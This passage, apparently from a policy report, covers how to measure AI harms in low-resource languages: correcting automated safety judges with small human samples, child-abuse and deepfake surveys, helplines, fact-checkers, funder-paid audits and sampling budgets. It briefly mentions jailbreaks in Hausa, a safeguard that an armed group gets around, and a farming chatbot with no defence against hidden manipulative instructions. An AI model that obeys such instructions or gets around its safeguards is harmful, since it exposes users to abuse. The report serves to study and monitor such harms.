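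A judge may be checked in only one of the languages it grades. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for instance, built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where such ratings already existed. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges in low-resource languages. In one of these, Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had three models score answers in Yoruba, and no person evaluated the results.

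The record on safety is worse. By the review's classification, four of the 33 papers used judges to assess safety or toxicity, and three of those four did not check the judge directly. Four papers are too few to describe the field, and the archive leaves out much safety research, including the studies by Zhang and Choi, which did check their judges. The review recommends that people grade at least a small subset of answers in low-resource languages and that researchers report statistical uncertainty.

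### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A small human sample can do more than reveal that a judge is unreliable. It can also correct the judge's result, by a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference:

**corrected rate = the judge's rate on all answers + (the human rate − the judge's rate on the checked sample)**

Suppose a judge flags 4% of a model's 10,000 answers in Swahili as unsafe. Swahili speakers then grade 300 of these answers, chosen at random. They find 30 unsafe answers (10%), while the judge flagged 12 of the 300 (4%). The judge's rate is 6 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 4% + 6% = 10%.

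The uncorrected figure would have looked precise. With 10,000 answers, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.4 points, so a report could give the rate as 4%, plus or minus 0.4, when the best estimate is 10%. Grading another 10,000 answers with the same judge would narrow that margin without correcting the figure.

The corrected estimate's margin of error depends mainly on how often the judge and the human graders disagree. If every disagreement is an unsafe answer that the judge missed, they disagree on 18 of the 300 answers, or 6%. The 95% margin is then about 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 300), or 2.7 points. The 300 human grades alone would also give an estimate of 10%, but with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300), or 3.4 points.

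The judge therefore adds little: its 10,000 grades save people from grading about 170 answers. Without it, they could reach the same 2.7-point margin by grading about 470 answers instead of 300. A better judge would save much more grading. The table assumes that 10% of the answers are actually unsafe and that people check 300 of the 10,000.

| Judge | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| Catches 9 in 10 unsafe answers, with no false alarms | 1.3 |
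| Catches 4 in 10 unsafe answers, with no false alarms | 2.7 |
| No judge, human grades only | 3.4 |
| Flags 4% of answers at random | 4.1 |

With the first judge, 300 human grades are as informative as about 2,200 without a judge. Using the last judge makes the estimate less precise than one based on the human grades alone. An analyst would see in the sample that the last judge's flags were unrelated to the human grades, and could leave that judge out.

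The method therefore helps least where judges are weakest, which is often in the languages with the fewest human graders. Even there, it protects against a badly wrong result. In the joint exercise in ten languages, for example, the judge missed more than half of the unsafe answers on one Japanese dataset, and a random sample of a few hundred answers would have exposed the error.

Human graders must grade a random sample of the answers that the automated judge graded in each language, because the judge's mistakes can differ between languages. A sample of only the answers the judge flagged would leave out every harmful answer it missed.

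Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 74% of the time. Even if people check 300 answers and find that the judge missed nothing, it could still be missing dangerous answers at a rate of up to about 1%, or 100 in the full 10,000.

The correction brings the judge's average into line with the human graders' average, including any mistakes the graders share. It does not fix mistranslated questions. If a prompt about stealing a car is translated as a question about warming one, careful grading will not show whether the model would help with the theft, so native speakers would have to check the prompts as well as the answers. At 30 answers an hour, one speaker could grade 300 in ten hours, a small expense for a developer that already sells its model in that language.

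## Measuring harm directly where coverage is thin

A safety test in Yoruba can show how a model fails, but not how many Yoruba speakers it has harmed. Finding that out requires asking people, reading their complaints or examining the systems that affect them. Organisations in Africa, India and Latin America have tried several ways of doing this, and each method finds harms that are lost at a different stage before reaching an incident database.

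### Asking people

Surveys are most useful for harms that victims recognise but never report. Disrupting Harm, a project run by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 21 countries about sexual abuse involving digital technology. According to UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), fewer than 1% of cases had reached the police, a social worker or a helpline, and in more than 40% the child had told nobody.

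In nine of the countries, interviewers also asked whether someone had used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of the child in the past year. The researchers estimate that this had happened to over 1.1 million children. A few months earlier, UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) had put the figure at at least 1.2 million in 11 countries. The two estimates cover different sets of countries, so the lower one does not show a decline.

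ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026) describes a household survey of 1,029 children. Interviewers visited a random sample of homes between November 2024 and March 2025, and the children typed their answers to the most sensitive questions into a tablet themselves. About 3% said that someone had used AI to make fake sexual images of them, which would be roughly 490,000 Brazilian children by the project's own population figures. AIM records the entire survey as one incident, titled *AI-Facilitated Sexual Violence Against Children in Brazil* (OECD, 2026).

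The survey still missed some children. The response rate was 53%, and interviewers stayed out of unsafe or inaccessible areas, where 5% of the population lives. Children could not report a fake image they had never seen, and some who had seen one may have kept quiet. The researchers therefore think their results are probably underestimates.

Willingness to answer also varies between countries. The share of children who reported at least one of seven kinds of abuse ranged from 4% in Armenia to 43% in the Philippines. UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking countries by these figures, because a higher figure may mean that children there recognise abuse more readily and feel freer to talk about it. Surveys miss some cases too, although a case is usually much more likely to be recorded by a survey than by a database.

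Surveys are weaker when victims can't tell that AI played a part. In GASA's *State of Scams in Africa* (2026), 21% of 4,830 adults in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa said they had lost money to a scam of some kind. Asking the victims whether AI was involved would mostly produce guesses, since a good voice clone sounds like a real relative. It would be better to ask what happened and then investigate some of the cases. Even that wouldn't help a rejected borrower who doesn't know how the lender decided.

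Disrupting Harm cost $15 million for 25 countries, or $600,000 per country, though this also paid for interviews with survivors and officials and for reviews of national laws. Adding a few questions to an existing survey would be much cheaper. Afrobarometer, a research network, interviews 1,200 to 2,400 people face to face in each of about 40 African countries, in the language each person chooses (Afrobarometer, *Africans increasingly online but digital safety remains low*, 2026). Its telephone surveys are less suitable. One on digital safety in seven countries covered only adults who had a mobile phone and went online (TechAfrica News, *Afrobarometer Survey Highlights Digital Literacy and Cybersecurity Gaps Across Seven African Countries*, 2026), which would leave out people such as an offline farmer whose benefits an algorithm had stopped.

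New questions could also fill a gap in Disrupting Harm. The project surveyed six countries in eastern and southern Africa before it had a question about AI, and Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Disrupting Harm* lists only two African countries for the second round, Morocco and Tunisia.

### What 1,000 interviews can show

Suppose that 1% of a country's adults lost money to a cloned voice last year, and that surveyors interview 1,000 adults chosen at random. They should find about ten victims. The 95% margin of error is:

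**1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000) = 0.6 percentage points**

The survey would therefore usually put the rate somewhere between 0.4% and 1.6%. That is imprecise, but it is enough to tell a health or police ministry that the problem affects many thousands of people. Much rarer harms will probably not appear at all:

| Share of people harmed | Expected victims among 1,000 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
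| 10% | 100 | Almost zero |
| 1% | 10 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

In a country with 50 million adults, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 has 5,000 victims. If a survey of 1,000 adults found none of them, the result would be compatible with any rate up to about 0.3%, or 150,000 victims. If the survey happened to find one, the estimate would be 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. Surveyors would need about 30,000 interviews to have a 95% chance of finding at least one victim.

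Mistaken answers also distort estimates of rare harms. If 1 in 200 unaffected people misunderstands the question and says yes, 1,000 interviews will produce about five false reports. The estimate for the 1% harm would rise to about 1.5%, which is tolerable. For the harm that affects 1 in 10,000, nearly every yes would be wrong, and more interviews would not help.

National surveys also usually interview several people in each chosen neighbourhood to save on travel. Neighbours tend to have similar experiences, so the true margin of error is often wider than the formula gives.

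### Local monitors and tiplines

Local monitors can find rare cases because they search for them or give people somewhere to report them. They mainly fix failures at the capture stage, where a harm is known locally but no database records it.

The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found that 219 of its fact-checks in 2025, or 20.5%, were of AI-generated content, up from 108 in 2024. Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, checked 39 AI-generated videos or images in 2025. BOOM's count is more than five times as high in the same country, so a monitor's count depends heavily on its staff and what they choose to check. An international database would get a very different picture of India depending on which of the two sites it relied on.

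The public can help choose what a monitor checks. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a WhatsApp tipline where anyone can send audio or video they suspect is fake (World Economic Forum, 2024). It launched in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu as part of Meta's work with fact-checkers (TVNews4U, 2024). People who speak only Bengali or Marathi would have found it harder to use. People who are fooled by a fake also won't send it in, and few victims would forward an intimate fake of themselves.

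Some harms emerge only through months of investigation. The newsroom Decode and the research group Tattle took three months to trace the business behind AI "undressing" tools, according to the Pulitzer Center. They found Telegram bots that recruited Indian payment agents on commission, and venture-backed start-ups that profited from the trade. This kind of investigation shows how a harm works and whom a regulator could stop, but not how many women the tools have harmed.

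### Helplines and police records

Victims who would never speak to a journalist may call a helpline. The Rati Foundation's Meri Trustline in India takes reports by telephone, WhatsApp, email and X, according to IWF's *Meri Trustline*. Roughly 10% of its cases involve AI-manipulated images, according to StopVAW's *India*. NWM India reports that 92% of the women who contacted the helpline about deepfake abuse were not celebrities.

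The helpline's records help offset the press's and researchers' focus on public figures. But they may underrepresent public figures, who can call a lawyer instead. The 10% is a share of the cases people brought to the helpline, so it could rise because AI abuse became more common or because women learned that the helpline dealt with it.

Helplines need trained counsellors and safe ways to handle evidence. For example, a Trustline counsellor can send a child a single-use link for submitting sexual images directly to analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, who assess them.

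Police figures have broader coverage but may not reliably identify which crimes involved AI. Based on survey data from 36 member countries, INTERPOL (2026) reported that AI was behind 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* gives the number of countries as 26. INTERPOL also found that police forces' readiness for AI was alarmingly low, so it is unclear how they could tell that AI was involved in more than half of the crimes. AIM also recorded this continent-wide assessment as a single entry, OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026).

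### Records that companies hold

Companies may hold many more complaints than the police do. Of the Brazilian children who suffered abuse on social media, 38% had reported it in the app where it happened. If platforms published the number of these complaints by country, language and type of harm, along with their numbers of users, outsiders could calculate complaints per user.

A chatbot developer could measure harm in a random sample of conversations. Suppose people hold 2 million conversations with its model in Hausa in a month, and Hausa speakers read 1,000 of them and find harmful replies in five. The estimated rate is 0.5%, or 10,000 conversations, with a plausible range of about 3,000 to 23,000. This method measures harm per use more directly than any other, and it works even if users never notice that an answer was wrong.

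Reviewing chatbot conversations for harm costs little money, but strangers would have to read private conversations. Publishing detailed figures for a language with few users could identify someone. The method also misses people harmed by someone else's use of the chatbot, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Outsiders would need to check the company's definition of "harmful", since the company has an interest in reporting a low number.

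### Audits that funders pay for

A funder can often get auditors access to a system that is closed to outsiders. The institution that had financed the child-welfare model in Latin America requested its audit, which gave the auditors broad access to the data. Amnesty International, by contrast, never got access to Telangana's welfare software. Audits with inside access can reveal harms that surveys and helplines miss.

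Shorter assessments are an alternative to full audits. Between 2022 and 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's firm, Eticas, carried out 13 of them in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with the German development agency GIZ. Most took place early in a project, when changes are easier to make. For software that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, the assessors recommended including more women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before publishing any records. For a landslide warning system in Rwanda, they recommended adding population and construction data, because historical records alone would not show who is at risk now. A platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had careful checks on its answers but no structured defence against hidden instructions designed to manipulate the model.

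Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe these as small projects on modest budgets, though they give no prices. An early assessment can prevent harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm occurs once people use the system.

Funders also have no influence over systems they don't fund. A new condition in a development bank's grants would not affect a commercial lender, a state that builds software with its own tax revenue, or the maker of an undressing app.

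### Whether money or capacity is the obstacle

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that few audits take place in the Global South because funding is lacking, not capacity. They say skilled auditors will appear once somebody pays for audits. About a dozen institutions supply most of the estimated $350–600 million a year for AI in international development, and the two researchers know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They want funders to require evaluation, pay for it within each project's budget and agree on publication before anyone knows the results.

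Their best precedent is in medicine, where journal editors began in 2005 to require researchers to register clinical trials as a condition of publication. Registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share with positive results fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards, which suggests that selective reporting had hidden many disappointing results. But medicine already had plenty of people who could run trials. Environmental assessment is a closer parallel because, according to the paper, lenders' conditions helped create the profession in developing countries.

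The paper's own record supports a narrower claim, that funders can hire experienced auditors. When a funder paid for an audit, the work went to a firm that had already done several hundred audits and assessments. It is unclear whether funding would also produce local auditors, but funders could test this by reserving some contracts for local teams and seeing who bids.

The paper also calls state capacity "the binding constraint", which seems to contradict its main argument. The two can be reconciled because the main argument is about who examines a system, while the claim about state capacity is about who acts on its output. A landslide warning saves nobody if no official can take it to the village. An audit likewise changes little unless some office has the staff to correct the system.

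Orembo argues that Africa first needs institutions that can produce their own evidence on safety. She proposes a regional institute under the African Union, because 54 countries could not each staff one. The institute would need money, so her proposal partly overlaps with Galdon Clavell and Magaard's. The institute would also need a right to inspect systems, or it could be refused as Amnesty was.

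Iradukunda would support the people closest to the harm, including researchers, journalists, civil-society groups and governments. She also wants countries to share incident information, because the same models are used almost everywhere and a safeguard that Boko Haram can get around will not stop other groups either. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent international mechanism for documenting AI harms, with stable funding and common standards for the groups that already do this work.

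There are serious objections to all of these proposals:

- **Burden on small developers.** If an audit cost $50,000, it would take 1% of a $5 million grant but half of a $100,000 one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would scale the evaluation to the system's power over people, and the GIZ assessments suggest that a lighter version can still be useful. At present, though, a small team that follows every recommendation gets no certificate or advantage in return.
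- **Funders' reluctance to publish failures.** An audit can embarrass the institution that paid for the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the unpublished child-welfare audit more alarming than the published one on Robot Laura. A publication clause would help, but a nervous funder could still choose a lenient auditor. A public register of audits, with an entry made when each one begins, would at least reveal which reports never appeared. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's firm would profit from compulsory audits, which is a reason to let funders choose among many auditors.
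- **Risks to people who report.** In Brazil, threats from the perpetrator were the second most common reason children gave for not going to the authorities or a helpline, and some families blamed the child. An employee who exposes a ministry's software could lose their job. Even without a name, a record that gives a victim's village, age and date of abuse may identify them, so local groups need to remove such details before they share it.
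- **Conflicts of interest in government.** A ministry may be running the system that harms people. Money for monitoring should therefore also go to journalists and researchers who do not depend on the ministry.
- **Nobody to receive the information.** Iradukunda suggests sharing incidents through the international network of AI safety institutes. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the institutes' mandates do not include monitoring systems already in use. They would probably want to hear about a Hausa jailbreak, preferably in private so that others could not copy it, but might have no use for a report about a faulty welfare list.

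The case for making funders pay to measure harm is strongest for public systems that depend on their money. This requirement would do little to measure harm from scams, deepfakes and commercial software, which local journalists and helplines are more likely to learn about.

### How to spend a small budget

A monitor with little money has to choose between learning how common a harm is and finding as many cases as possible. Suppose a lender refused 100,000 loan applications last year and 2,000 of the refusals were wrong. Half of the wrong refusals were in two poor districts, which had only 5,000 refusals between them. The monitor can afford to check 1,000 refusals.

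| Plan | Wrong refusals found, on average | Estimated national rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random from the whole country | 20 | 2%, give or take 0.9 points |
| 1,000 at random from the two districts | 200 | None |
| 700 from the whole country, 300 from the two districts | 74 | 2%, give or take 1.0 points |

The second plan finds the most victims, but its 20% error rate is ten times the national rate. The mixed plan finds almost four times as many victims as the first and loses very little precision, but the monitor must calculate the national rate from the 700 random checks alone.

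Complaints, helpline calls and local reporters can help the monitor decide where to aim the other 300. If it chose two ordinary districts by mistake, it would find about 17 wrong refusals instead of 20, so a bad guess makes little difference. The random checks also cover districts that nobody suspects, including those where people have no helpline to call.

The same trade-off applies to surveys. A monitor with a budget for only 1,000 interviews across ten countries of similar size could still estimate the overall rate of a harm that affects 1% of people to within about 0.6 percentage points. But each country's figure would come from only 100 people and would be almost useless.

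### When better reporting looks like more harm

Any of these efforts will raise recorded harm at first, because more victims come forward, some with old cases, and staff get better at recognising AI. The increase slows once the share of victims who report stops growing.

In Brazil, reported cases of obtaining, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse material rose from 1,767 in 2020 to 3,158 in 2024. In the survey, about 3% of children said that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission in the past year, which implies roughly 490,000 children. The two measures don't cover exactly the same acts, but if three more victims in every thousand had gone to the police, that would explain the whole increase.

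To keep rising counts from being misread, a monitor can announce in advance that they will rise and give the date a new helpline opened or added a language. It can list harms by the year they happened as well as the year they were reported, so that a backlog does not look like a rise in new harms. It can also keep a separate count of cases from the older channels, though some people who would have used those will switch to the new helpline.

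The best check is to repeat a survey with the same wording and ask victims whether they reported the harm. Suppose researchers interview 1,000 people each year in a country of 10 million adults, and each year 100 of those interviewed have lost money to a certain scam. Five of the 100 reported it in the first year and 15 in the second, after a publicity campaign. Official reports would triple from about 50,000 to 150,000, while the estimated number of victims stayed at 1 million.

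Even here, chance could account for much of the change from five to 15. For a harm that affects 1% of people, the survey would include only about ten victims a year, too few to show whether reporting had changed. In that case, surveyors could combine data from several years or similar countries, or ask about a more common harm that people report through the same helpline.
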